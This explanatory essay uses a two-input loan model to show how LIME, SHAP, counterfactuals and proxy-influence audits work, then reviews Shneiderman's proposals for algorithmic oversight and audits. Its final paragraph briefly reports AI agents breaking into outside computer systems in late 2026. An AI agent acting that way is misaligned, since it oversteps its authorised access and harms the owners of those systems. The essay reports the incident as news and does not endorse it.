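Three of the survey's six authors and new colleagues later published *Benchmarking and survey of explanation methods for black box models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2023). It sorts methods by the type of explanation they return and by the format of the data, which suits an auditor who already knows what form of evidence a regulator or a board will accept. The paper also compares how different explanations look, and a companion website lists new methods as they appear.

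The most useful addition for an auditor is the benchmark. Bodria and colleagues scored a selection of the most robust and widely used methods on several quantitative measures, so readers could compare the methods' performance as well as their purpose. But a method that scores well on a benchmark may still do badly on the bank's model, so the auditor would have to measure its fidelity again there.

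Researchers have also paid more attention to evaluating explanations in general, and the properties that the 2018 survey asked for now have a large literature. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) systematically reviews ways to evaluate explanations and proposes a common framework for them. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) drew on 30 peer-reviewed surveys of such properties, all published since 2022. So many surveys suggest that auditors now have several lists of criteria to choose from but no agreed standard list.

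Explanation methods are now commonly grouped by the access they require, which the 2018 problem definitions leave open. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) divides them into white-box and black-box methods. This division matches an auditor's choice more directly than the survey's note on whether a method is generalizable, though the two overlap. Neither covers what an auditor should do with only a fixed set of past decisions.

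Users have also become more prominent in recent papers. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) keeps the basic division between interpretable models and post-hoc methods, but states which kinds of user each approach is meant for. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) collects definitions of explainable AI, which still differ. Some describe techniques for making black boxes transparent, while another describes a way of designing systems so that explanations help people trust a recommendation as much as it deserves. An auditor would compare the explanation with the model under the first kind of definition, but would have to observe users under the second.

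Post-hoc methods still dominate, which the 2025 survey of the machine learning workflow attributes to black-box models often outperforming interpretable ones. The 2026 assessment against the EU AI Act left out models that are interpretable from the start and included trees and rules only as surrogates, so it doesn't cover the fourth problem in Guidotti's 2018 survey. An auditor who wants to know whether the bank needed a black box would still need another source.

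Researchers are still looking for a common framework. In October 2026, eight years after Guidotti and colleagues asked for a shared formal definition, *GFGE* (2026) proposed another framework to unify explanation methods.

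## How do the explanation methods work on an audited model?

The main explanation methods are easier to follow on a model with two inputs, though a bank's real model may have hundreds. Suppose the first input is 1 if the applicant has a steady income and 0 if not, and the second is 1 if her postcode is on a list of areas the bank favours and 0 if not. The model turns these into a score, and the bank grants the loan if the score is at least 0.6.

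| Steady income | Favoured postcode | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Grant |

The refused applicant in the examples below is (1,0), who has a steady income and a postcode that is not on the list. Her score is f(1,0) = 0.4. An auditor who had this table would not need an explanation method, because they could read from it that a favoured postcode adds 0.3 to the score of someone without a steady income and 0.5 to the score of someone with one. But real models have far too many possible inputs for such a table, so auditors have to rely on methods that show part of it.

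### Surrogate trees

To build a surrogate tree, the auditor sends the model a set of applications, records its decisions, and trains a decision tree on both. At each branch, the training program picks the question that best separates the refused applications from the granted ones. Trepan, the 1996 method, also considers the tree's estimated fidelity so far. Guidotti and colleagues describe a later variant, DecText, which tries replacing branches with a single decision and keeps the smaller tree if its fidelity is higher.

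For the loan model, the tree might test income first and then, for people with a steady income, postcode. Its rule is "grant only if both are 1", which matches all four decisions, so its fidelity is 100%. The auditor learns that the model rejects any applicant whose postcode is off the list.

A tree with postcode as its first question would match the decisions just as well. Guidotti and colleagues note that an input's position in a tree gives a clue to its relevance, but the order of the questions here is arbitrary, so an auditor who took the first question for the most important one could be wrong.

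The tree also omits the scores. If the bank lowered its threshold from 0.6 to 0.5, everyone on the list would get a loan, with or without a steady income, and nobody else would. Decisions would then depend on postcode alone, which an auditor could not foresee from the original tree. An auditor who can obtain scores as well as decisions should ask for them.

An auditor can build this surrogate, like any other, just by querying the model. Because the model is so small, a file of past decisions would also be enough if it included all four types of applicant.

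### Partial dependence

Partial dependence shows how the average score changes with one input. The auditor takes a set of applications, sets every postcode to 0, leaves the incomes alone, and averages the scores. Then the auditor sets every postcode to 1 and does the same. If the four types of applicant are equally common, the results are:

- off the list: (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3
- on the list: (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.7

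A favoured postcode therefore raises the average score by 0.4. By the same calculation, steady income raises it by 0.3, from 0.35 to 0.65.

Partial dependence is more informative than comparing the average scores of people who live on and off the list, who may also differ in income. Suppose 45% of applicants are (0,0), 45% are (1,1), and the other two types make up 5% each. The average score is then 0.22 for people off the list and 0.86 for people on it, a gap of 0.64. Partial dependence still gives 0.3 and 0.7, a gap of 0.4, because half the applicants still have a steady income and the method sets everyone's postcode first to off the list, then to on it. The other 0.24 arises because people on the list are more likely to have a steady income. However, the method gives full weight to combinations that hardly occur in the data. In a real model, it could include the score of a 19-year-old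 with 30 years in the same job.

Averages can also mislead. The average of 0.7 is above the bank's threshold, but if the four types are equally common, the bank refuses half the applicants whose postcodes are on the list. Individual conditional expectation plots, which Goldstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, avoid this problem by drawing a separate line for each applicant. Here one line would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 and the other from 0.4 to 0.9. The auditor would see that postcode matters more for people with a steady income, and that only their line crosses the threshold.

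The survey covers both kinds of plot as methods of inspection. Both need query access, because the auditor has to submit applications with altered postcodes. Neither shows why the bank refused a particular person.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, to explain single decisions. The survey includes it under outcome explanation. LIME creates variations on one application, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the scores, giving more weight to the variations closest to the original. It chooses the linear model g that minimises

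sum of weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

over the variations z. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and the original application and σ is a width that the user sets. A small σ confines the explanation to very similar cases. LIME also limits how many inputs the linear model may use, so that people can read the result.

For the loan model, the variations can simply be the four types. Suppose the auditor sets σ so that the weight falls to a quarter for each input that differs. The refused applicant (1,0) then has weight 1, (0,0) and (1,1) have weight 1/4, and (0,1) has weight 1/16. The best linear fit is:

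g = 0.168 + 0.24 × income + 0.46 × postcode

For the applicant, the fit gives 0.408, close to the model's score of 0.4. The auditor learns that, for people like her, postcode matters about twice as much as income. But for an applicant at (0,1), who differs from her in both inputs, the fit gives 0.628, which would mean a loan, while the model's score is 0.5 and the bank refuses. This error is expected because LIME gave that type little weight, and it shows why an auditor shouldn't use one applicant's explanation for another.

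LIME's coefficients depend on σ. With a very small σ, they approach 0.2 for income and 0.5 for postcode, which are the effects of changing one input of this applicant at a time. With a very large σ, all four types count equally and the coefficients become 0.3 and 0.4, the same as the differences from partial dependence. An auditor who quotes LIME's coefficients should therefore state σ.

LIME only needs to query the model, though it may need thousands of queries for each decision. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 variations to explain a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one decision of an image classifier took about ten minutes.

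They also give an example of a fault LIME can reveal. A classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" correctly classified 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. The test posts came from the same collection, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem.

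Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may fit badly even close to the case being explained, and suggest measuring and reporting its fit on the variations. They also point out that some behaviour cannot be explained using the parts LIME works with. For images, LIME hides patches and records the effect, so it cannot show that a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia all over.

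### Shapley values

In game theory, a Shapley value is one player's share of what a group earns together. Lloyd Shapley proposed this way of dividing the earnings in 1953. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied it to models under the name SHAP. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players and divides among them the difference between an applicant's score and the score of a reference case, called the baseline.

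For a model with d inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S + i) − v(S) ]

S runs through every group of inputs other than i, including the empty group, and |S| is its size. v(S) is the model's score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the baseline's. The second bracket is the change in score when input i switches from the baseline's value to the applicant's. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the inputs in S switch before i, if the inputs switch in random order. With two inputs, each of the two possible orders has weight one half.

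Take the refused applicant (1,0) and the baseline (0,0), a person with neither advantage. If income switches first, the score goes from f(0,0) = 0.2 to f(1,0) = 0.4. Postcode then changes nothing, because she and the baseline are both off the list. If postcode switches first, the score stays at 0.2, and income then raises it to 0.4. So:

- income: ½ × (0.4 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.4 − 0.2) = +0.2
- postcode: ½ × (0.2 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.4 − 0.4) = 0

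Now take the baseline (1,1), a person who gets the loan. This time income is the same for both people and postcode differs:

- income: ½ × (0.9 − 0.9) + ½ × (0.4 − 0.4) = 0
- postcode: ½ × (0.4 − 0.9) + ½ × (0.4 − 0.9) = −0.5

Two auditors could do the arithmetic correctly on the same model and the same applicant and still reach different findings about postcode, because they compared her with different people. One who explained why she scored higher than someone with neither advantage could report that postcode played no part in her score. Another who explained why she scored lower than someone who got the loan could report that postcode accounted for the whole shortfall. The second comparison is more useful because the bank refused her, but the formula doesn't require it.

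| Baseline | Baseline's score | Income's share | Postcode's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 0.9 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (0,1) | 0.5 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Average over all four types | 0.5 | +0.125 | −0.225 |

In each row, the two shares add up to the applicant's score of 0.4 minus the baseline's score, so the figures look complete whichever baseline the auditor picks.

There is no standard baseline. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) cites advice from Google to use a single baseline only when there is an informative value to compare with. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), many users instead average over a set of baselines, as in the last row of the table. That avoids relying on one arbitrary case, but the result then depends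 on who is in the set. An auditor should choose the baseline or set before calculating anything and state it in the report. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting such assumptions.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy a set of reasonable conditions, which may make the method sound more objective than it is. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reply that there are several ways to apply the formula to a model, with very different results, so the proof does not single out one answer. Some versions give credit to inputs the model does not use.

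Suppose a second bank's model ignores income and scores people 1 if their postcode is on the list and 0 otherwise. One version of the method defines v(S) as the average score of all applicants who share this applicant's values for the inputs in S, instead of using a baseline case. If 45% of applicants are (0,0), 45% are (1,1) and 5% are each of the other types, the average score is 0.5 overall but 0.9 among people with a steady income, because most of them live in listed postcodes. For the applicant (1,0), income then gets a share of +0.2, although the model never uses it. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses an input should avoid this version.

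Calculating Shapley values exactly takes 2ᵈ evaluations of v, which is rarely feasible for more than about 20 inputs. KernelSHAP estimates them from a sample by fitting a weighted linear model, much as LIME does, and needs only to query the model. TreeSHAP is exact and fast, but it works only on models made of decision trees and needs access to their internals. *A Framework for Auditing Multilevel Models using Explainability Methods* (Bhaumik, Dey and Kayal, 2022) tried SHAP and LIME on an insurance model and found that they occasionally got even the direction of an input's effect wrong.

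The survey covers some earlier methods that borrow from game theory, including one that Štrumbelj and Kononenko published in 2010, but it does not include SHAP, although SHAP appeared in 2017.

### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give counterfactual explanations a fixed form. Each consists of the score and the input values that led to it, followed by other values for those inputs that would have led to a different score, with everything else the same.

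Changing only the postcode of applicant (1,0) raises her score from 0.4 to 0.9 and gets her the loan. An auditor can confirm this with two queries. Unlike a Shapley value, this explanation needs no baseline, and it covers the decision as well as the score.

The other refused applicants would get different explanations. For (0,1), a steady income would be enough. For (0,0), neither change would be enough alone, since the scores would be 0.4 and 0.5, so the explanation has to mention both. An auditor who read only the letters to refused applicants on the list would always see income mentioned but never postcode. Running the test on everyone is better. If the four types are equally common, changing only the postcode would reverse one refusal in three.

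Real applications have many inputs, so there are usually several counterfactuals for the same refusal, such as £5,000 more income or a smaller loan. Which change is smallest depends on how one compares pounds of income with, say, years in a job. Wachter and colleagues leave that choice open and suggest that several varied counterfactuals may help people more than the single closest one. They also suggest considering what a person can change, since moving house to get a loan is rarely practical.

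Counterfactual explanations were meant to help applicants, rather than auditors, understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. For these purposes, they do not require knowledge of how inputs affect each other in the real world. But the applicant might have to give up her job to move to a favoured postcode. She would then be (0,1), whom the bank also refuses, so the counterfactual would be bad advice even though it is true of the model.

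This paper is also missing from the survey. The most similar method there, by Tolomei and colleagues (2017), recommends changes that would turn a negative decision into a positive one. It works only on collections of decision trees and uses their internals, whereas an auditor can check a counterfactual on any model just by querying it.

### Finding the influence of a hidden trait

The loan model has no field for ethnicity, so an auditor cannot repeat Collier's experiment on it, but the list of postcodes could still put one ethnic group at a disadvantage. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of redlining, in which American lenders left race out of their decisions but used zip codes, which were strongly linked to race in segregated areas.

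One method that the survey lists under inspection measures how much a trait influences a model indirectly, through other inputs. The auditor changes those inputs as little as possible until they no longer reveal the trait, then runs the same model again. If the model performs differently, it was using information about the trait.

Suppose there are 100 applicants in each of two ethnic groups, A and B. Half of each group have a steady income, wherever they live. In group A, 80 people live in favoured postcodes, and in group B only 20 do. The bank grants loans to 40 people in group A and 10 in group B. The audit then has four steps:

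1. Calculate how common favoured postcodes are in each group: 80% and 20%.
2. Take the median of these figures, which for two groups is the midpoint, 50%.
3. Change the postcodes of 30 people in group A to one off the list and of 30 people in group B to one on it, choosing evenly between people with and without a steady income. Postcode now reveals nothing about ethnicity. Income did not reveal anything to begin with, so it stays as it is.
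4. Run the model on the altered applications. In group A, 15 people lose their loans, and in group B, 15 people gain one.

For an input with many values, such as income, the auditor matches the groups rank by rank. If someone 30% of the way up group A earns £24,000 and someone at the same point in group B earns £18,000, the auditor changes both incomes to £21,000. People keep their order within their group, so the model can still distinguish high earners from low earners.

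Adler and colleagues define the influence of a trait as the model's accuracy on the original data minus its accuracy on the altered data. This measure requires the correct answers and gave erratic results when the model was poor. They therefore also count how many of the model's own decisions stay the same after the alteration. Here 170 of 200 do, so the influence is 15 percentage points. This figure does not show which group benefits, so the auditor must also check whose decisions changed.

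In one test, Adler and colleagues used a small decision tree and three inputs that carried the same information in different forms. The tree used only the first input, and an earlier method, which scrambled the inputs, showed no influence from the other two. When Adler and colleagues removed the information in either of those two, the tree's agreement with its original decisions fell to 53%, about as low as for the input it did use. Their method is useful for finding proxies, but a high influence score does not show that the model uses an input directly.

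The auditor needs to know each applicant's ethnicity, which the bank may not have recorded, and must be able to submit altered applications. The method also treats the other inputs one at a time, so it may leave some traces of ethnicity in them. For example, renting and working nights might each be equally common in two ethnic groups, while the combination is much more common in one.

### From influence to unlawful discrimination

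Suppose two banks use this loan model and have identical applicants. One bank drew up its list from areas where its past borrowers had repaid reliably, and the other copied an old map that left out minority neighbourhoods. Every method described here would give the same results for both banks. As with the program at St George's, the auditor would have to find out separately where the rules came from.

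A counterfactual is enough to show a breach of a rule that bans the use of postcodes outright. If the rule instead bans ethnic discrimination, the auditor also has to establish how closely the list follows ethnicity and, where the law allows a justification, whether the bank has one. The method of Adler and colleagues helps with the first question, but none of the methods can be used to establish whether the bank has a justification.

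A finding of no influence does not clear the bank either. Changing the postcode never changes the decision for applicants without a steady income, so an auditor who tested only them would wrongly conclude that the list did not affect who gets a loan.

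## What did Shneiderman object to, and what did he propose?

Ben Shneiderman's work on overseeing algorithms began as a response to accidents. His 2016 opinion piece opens with the crash of a driverless car, then discusses services that also depend on complex algorithms, such as financial trading and healthcare. He wanted to determine who should check such systems and at what stage. His doubts about post-hoc explanations make up a small part of his writing.

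### Oversight before, during and after use

In 2016, Shneiderman proposed three forms of independent oversight. Reviewers would examine the plans for a system before anyone used it, monitors would watch it while it ran, and investigators would study any disaster afterwards.

In *Algorithmic Accountability* (2017), a lecture at the Alan Turing Institute in London, he matched these with existing institutions. Zoning boards review building plans in advance, the Federal Reserve monitors American banks continuously, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes. If the bank in the previous section had faced all three kinds of oversight, reviewers could have asked, before the model refused anyone, where the bank's list of favoured postcodes came from. Monitors might have noticed refusals doubling in one district, and investigators could have questioned the people who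 wrote the list.

Shneiderman also wanted a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the NTSB. He suggested it in 2016 and called for it in the 2017 lecture, according to Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars*. The board would review high-stakes algorithms, disclose how they work, investigate failures and tell the public what it found. Quartz pointed out that Shneiderman is not an expert in machine learning.

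A board that discloses how algorithms work would need something close to an explanation, and one of the lecture slides reads "Open the black box", but Shneiderman did not make explanation a minimum requirement. The slides also list seven principles that the computing society ACM had published that year. One holds institutions responsible for their algorithms even where nobody can feasibly explain the results, so a bank that could not say why its model refused someone would still have to answer for the refusal. Another only encourages institutions to produce explanations.

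Shneiderman knew that overseers can be weak. He said their strength depends on how independent they are and whether they can subpoena evidence and enforce their recommendations. He also opposed "hold harmless" contracts, in which a customer agrees not to hold the supplier liable. In the Science Friday radio interview *Can You Hold an Algorithm Accountable?*, he said lawyers had told him that existing liability law was probably good enough if people applied it.

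### Fifteen recommendations

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman argues against an assumption engineers had made since the 1970s, that more automation must mean less human control. He treats the two as separate and wants designers to aim for high levels of both. His examples include surgical robots, which let surgeons make finer incisions than they could unaided.

His main example of the danger is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes. Its flight-control software relied on a single sensor, the manual did not mention the software, and Boeing had not trained pilots to override it. The pilots did not know that the software existed, what it was doing or how to stop it. An attribution score for each input would not have given them this information. Much of what Shneiderman means by making a system comprehensible is providing basic information of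 this kind, which a company can do without any of the methods in the Pisa survey.

He makes an exception for devices such as airbags and pacemakers, which must act too fast for anyone to intervene. For these he relies on careful design, extensive testing and monitoring during use.

In October 2020 he published 15 recommendations at three levels, which *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (2020) lists on a single page.

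| Level | Aim | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Reliable systems | Audit trails and analysis tools; software engineering workflows; verification and validation testing; bias testing; explainable user interfaces |
| Organisation | A safety culture | Commitment from leaders; hiring and training for safety; reporting of failures and near misses; internal review boards; alignment with industry standards |
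| Industry | Trustworthy certification | Government regulation; external audits by accounting firms; insurance against AI failures; civil society organisations; professional bodies and research institutes |

Only one of the 15, explainable user interfaces, is directly about explanations. A bank could follow most of the others while using a model that nobody understands.

Shneiderman expected that software teams might call the practices luxuries and that companies under deadline pressure might adopt them half-heartedly. He answered that companies could publish annual safety reports with standard measures and have outsiders check them. Accounting firms often have close relationships with their clients' internal audit committees, and in 2021 he counted this as an advantage because it makes clients more likely to act on the auditors' advice. But the same closeness can make an auditor reluctant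 to report bad news, as the precedents from other industries suggest. He presented the whole list as a way to start discussions that might lead to validated practices, so an auditor should read it as a set of proposals.

### The objection to post-hoc explanations

Shneiderman gave his objection most directly in an interview for the podcast Experiencing Data, while he was still working on his book *Human-Centered AI*, which came out in January 2022. He found the idea behind post-hoc methods such as LIME and Shapley values appealing but had not seen "too many success stories". He had looked for years before finding a good user interface for such explanations. He also thought that none of the 11 projects in the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, had properly worked out what an explanation should look like to the person reading it.

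Shneiderman complained that people had got little use out of LIME and Shapley values, not that these methods describe models wrongly. His evidence was his own search for examples. He is an expert judge of interfaces, but he did not say how many examples he had examined. Poor presentation also matters less to an auditor than to a loan applicant, because a trained auditor can work from a spreadsheet of LIME coefficients that would baffle someone who only wants to know why the bank turned her down.

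Shneiderman preferred to prevent confusion, so that users would not need to ask for an explanation. His two examples were Amazon's checkout, which takes a customer through a purchase in steps, and TurboTax, which does the same for a tax return. In both, users can see what happened at each step, go back and change things. But these programs mostly follow rules that people wrote in advance. A tax return has a line for every figure that affects the result, whereas a neural network has no such sequence of steps for a designer to display. The examples show that step-by-step interfaces can make complicated procedures manageable, but not how well they would work with a model that learned its rules from data.

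In his June 2022 keynote, *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman used mortgages to illustrate the alternative. He compared a post-hoc report on a mortgage application with a "prospective user interface", which people can use before the decision. He wanted such interfaces to be visual and interactive, so that people could explore. Suppose a woman wants to borrow £200,000. With a post-hoc report, she applies, waits, and reads that her income was too low for the loan. With a prospective interface, she could lower the amount until she found that the bank would lend her £170,000, then apply for that and have no refusal to ask about.

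She would also have found a counterfactual explanation herself, so the bank would not have had to choose one for her from the many that might apply. Wachter and colleagues left that choice open.

Shneiderman still saw a role for explanations. In the keynote slides, the recommendation for explainable user interfaces still includes local and global retrospective explanations, and it adds preventing confusion as a new goal. In 2021, he called prevention a complement to explanation. He also gave a reason for explainability unrelated to applicants: it helps engineers find errors in their algorithms and anomalies in their data. Auditors look for the same faults, so his critique does not support dropping explanations from audits.

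### An audit scheme without a duty to explain

In 2021, Falco, Shneiderman and 18 colleagues turned some of these ideas into an audit scheme in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*. They propose that independent auditors check risk assessments, audit trails and adherence to local rules. The group included a former chairman of the NTSB, two NASA engineers and an employee of the reinsurer Swiss Re.

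For the risk assessment, developers and operators identify what could go wrong before they put a system into use, and disclose the risks and what they did to reduce them. Falco and colleagues consider this disclosure critical even if nobody can explain the algorithm. Developers can find risks by stress testing, by mathematical proof for features they understand well, and by asking the people who use the system. They have to repeat the work if the system keeps learning, since their assumptions may become outdated. The bank might disclose that its model's training data included few borrowers under 25, so a member of staff reviews their applications. A regulator could judge whether that was good enough without knowing how the model uses age.

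But a company can only disclose the risks it knows about. Falco and colleagues admit that developers may miss some, so they want assessments to consider everyone a system might affect. An explanation sometimes reveals a fault that nobody had thought to list. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier was sorting posts about religion by the word "Posting", a risk its developers would probably not have declared.

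The audit trail is modelled on the flight recorder, so it stores the surrounding circumstances as well as what the system did. Each industry would choose what to record. A medical device would log every keypress, along with the time and its sensor readings. Trading firms already record each trade, but Falco and colleagues think the firms may need to record more about how the machine contributed to the decision. Falco and colleagues also want developers to share anonymised records of accidents and near misses in a public database. Aviation does this only partly, since airlines report individual incidents voluntarily and the public sees only aggregate analyses.

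Adherence means following the rules of each place and industry where a system operates. A robot in a care home might have to follow a city's privacy rules as well as national healthcare rules. If an audit raised doubts, an oversight board for that industry would decide. Falco and colleagues prefer many boards to one large regulator because they expect smaller ones to be more agile, though they accept that running them would cost money.

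The auditor would apply rules that a system either meets or fails. This works well for a requirement such as "the bank keeps a record of every decision for six years", but less well for a ban on ethnic discrimination, where the auditor has to weigh evidence and justifications. Falco and colleagues chose to concentrate on safety and mention social justice only as an area where the scheme might also be useful.

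Three kinds of institution could make companies submit to these audits. Insurers could refuse to cover a system without one. Courts could treat an audit as part of the care a company owes to others. Government agencies could require audits or reward them. Falco and colleagues would start with rewards, such as tax benefits, while regulators are still learning about the risks. Auditors who gave false assurances would risk their reputations, but they faced no legal penalty when the paper appeared. The paper suggests licensing auditors so that they could lose the right to practise.

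Falco and colleagues say their scheme still needs testing on working systems. Some of them also had an interest in it. The paper declares that Falco and Shneiderman were fellows of ForHumanity, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI, and that ForHumanity's executive director was a co-author.

### What an auditor could learn from the interface

An interface for applicants can help an auditor if it runs the bank's real model, because it then gives anyone a form of black-box access. In the two-input loan model, an applicant could recover the full table of scores by trying all four combinations of income and postcode. Collier used a similar screen at St George's, meant only for staff, and exposed the program's bias with two entries.

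But the bank would decide which inputs to display. Suppose its interface let people change their income but kept the postcode fixed and hidden. The refused applicant (1,0) would see a score of 0.4 with a steady income and 0.2 without one. Both are below the threshold of 0.6, and she would never learn that a favoured postcode would raise her score to 0.9. The bank might also run a simplified calculator behind the interface instead of the model. An auditor should get a list of the model's inputs from another source, submit the same applications to the interface and the model, and count how often their results agree.

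Even a complete and accurate interface would not show why a model makes mistakes. If someone had wrongly recorded hundreds of defaults in one district, the model would learn to give low scores there, and the screen would look the same as if the defaults were real. The auditor would have to compare the training data with the original loan records to find the error.

Exploring in advance most helps people who can change what the decision depends on. A mortgage applicant can ask for a smaller loan, but a prisoner seeking parole, another of Shneiderman's examples, cannot change the offence. Nor could an applicant to St George's change where she was born. They might still learn from the interface that they had grounds for a complaint, but using it would not prevent the refusal.

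Shneiderman could reply that he never offered the interface as a complete audit. His list also includes bias testing, which would look at whole groups of applicants, and workflows for collecting and cleaning data, which might have caught the false defaults. This is fair, but it means that prevention replaces explanations for some users, while auditors need them as much as before.

### Records and causes

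An audit trail may record every event without showing what caused any of them. For the refused applicant, a good log would hold the date, the model version, her income and postcode, the score of 0.4, the threshold and the refusal, but none of these entries would show that her postcode caused the refusal.

If the bank has kept the version of the model named in the log, the auditor can often find out whether the postcode affected the decision by running the case again with only the postcode changed. This test requires both the log and the stored model. If the bank has overwritten the old version, the auditor has only a file of past decisions, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of income from that of postcode. A requirement for audit trails should therefore make companies keep old versions of their models as well as the logs.

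Investigators can trace a flight recorder's readings to a cause because engineers know how each part of an aircraft works. In the 737 MAX, they could connect repeated movements of the nose to a particular piece of software and the sensor that fed it. They can't do the same with a log of a neural network's inputs and outputs, because nobody has a comparable account of what happens in between. Experiments with altered inputs help by showing which inputs matter, and explanation methods try to fill in more of what is missing.

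Falco and colleagues anticipate part of this. They describe an accident investigation as a human process, in which people collect witness testimony and forensic evidence and interpret them alongside the recorder's data. They also concede that robotics and AI lacked both standard recorders and established procedures for such investigations. Their answer suits causes outside the model, such as the selection panel's bias at St George's, but helps less when the cause is in the model's weights, because there may be no witness to ask about it.

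People can sometimes repair damage without knowing its cause. Shneiderman's example is the flash crash, in which trading algorithms wipe out billions of dollars within minutes. He wrote in 2020 that market managers can often repair the damage afterwards if they have adequate logs. They can use the logs to find the trades they need to review, even if they don't know why the algorithms sold. The bank could likewise use its log to find everyone it refused during a faulty month and reconsider their applications, though it still wouldn't know whether the fault might return.

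### Can people do the overseeing?

Shneiderman's proposals depend on people at every stage, but Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people often cannot provide the oversight expected of them. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that such oversight works, and that the available research suggests people cannot do it as the policies expect. He also argued that the policies do harm, because putting a person nominally in charge makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and lets the agency and its supplier escape accountability.

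Suppose the bank has a clerk approve each of the model's refusals. The clerk sees the score, has a few minutes per case and rarely hears whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so he or she has little to learn from. The clerk will probably agree with the model nearly every time, yet the bank can now say that a human made the decision. Experiments are needed to find out how much explanations help people in this position notice errors.

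Green's argument is much stronger against the human control that Shneiderman wants inside the organisation than against independent oversight. Green would shift the emphasis from individual overseers to institutions. An agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm, with evidence that any human oversight it planned would work, and the public could review and reject the plan. Shneiderman's review of plans happens at the same point and for much the same purpose. He could adopt Green's demand for evidence without changing anything else in his scheme.

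Shneiderman could also say that he wants the people inside to do a different task. In the podcast interview he asked for a control panel that shows a manager what a system is doing and what is going wrong. The manager would watch for a sudden change, such as refusals in a district rising from 10% to 30% in a week, and stop the model while someone looked into it, rather than approve refusals one by one. This seems more manageable, but Green's challenge applies here too. Shneiderman's examples, such as hospital control centres and the teams that operate NASA's Mars rovers, show that people can supervise complicated machines, but not that a bank manager would notice a slow drift in a lending model or dare to switch it off.

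Outside overseers can fail too. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* distinguishes two degrees of oversight and finds that overseers of both kinds may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. It proposes six principles for designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may fail. Shneiderman's questions about independence and subpoena power address incentives and access. He says less about competence, though he remarks in the podcast interview that outsiders who have looked at other companies' systems know how those systems failed. An auditor who has seen several lending models go wrong may know where to look for problems in another, even without an explanation of it.

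### Who takes the blame

In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), Gabriel Lima and colleagues argue that a system which gives reasons for its decisions may seem like an agent that deserves blame, which draws attention away from its developers. People may also blame those affected by a decision, because an explanation can make it seem that they controlled the result. A company could exploit both effects. If a bank writes to an applicant, "You were refused because your savings were too low", the refusal sounds like the applicant's own doing, and the letter doesn't mention that the bank chose to count savings.

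This supports Shneiderman's view that an explanation cannot replace accountability. He insists that only people can be morally or legally responsible, and that every supposedly autonomous device has an owner and someone who switches it on. But Lima and colleagues' argument also applies to the interface he prefers. An applicant who spent half an hour adjusting her loan on the screen before being refused would seem to have had even more control than one who only received a letter. The bank could say she had every chance to find a combination that worked.

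His proposals on liability address this problem. If contracts cannot release the supplier from liability, and the institution must answer for its algorithm even if it cannot explain the algorithm's decisions, then an explanation in a letter or an interface does not change who is responsible. Lima and colleagues similarly defend binding regulation to stop designers from escaping responsibility. A company's explanations are therefore no evidence that anyone there has accepted responsibility. An auditor has to look for that evidence separately, for instance by asking who approved the model and who can withdraw it.

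### Proposals for a safety board

Shneiderman returned to his proposal for a safety board in *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?*, a March 2023 essay for The Hill. He was more tentative this time, asking whether a new board could do for algorithms what the NTSB has done for aviation, or whether existing agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration could take on the work. He also considered roles for accounting firms and insurers. His examples of harm still went beyond physical accidents and included people who lose a job or fail to get a loan.

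The United States has not created such a board, but members of Congress proposed two partial versions in late 2026, after AI agents broke into outside computer systems. Companies largely investigate such incidents themselves, which critics see as a conflict of interest, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

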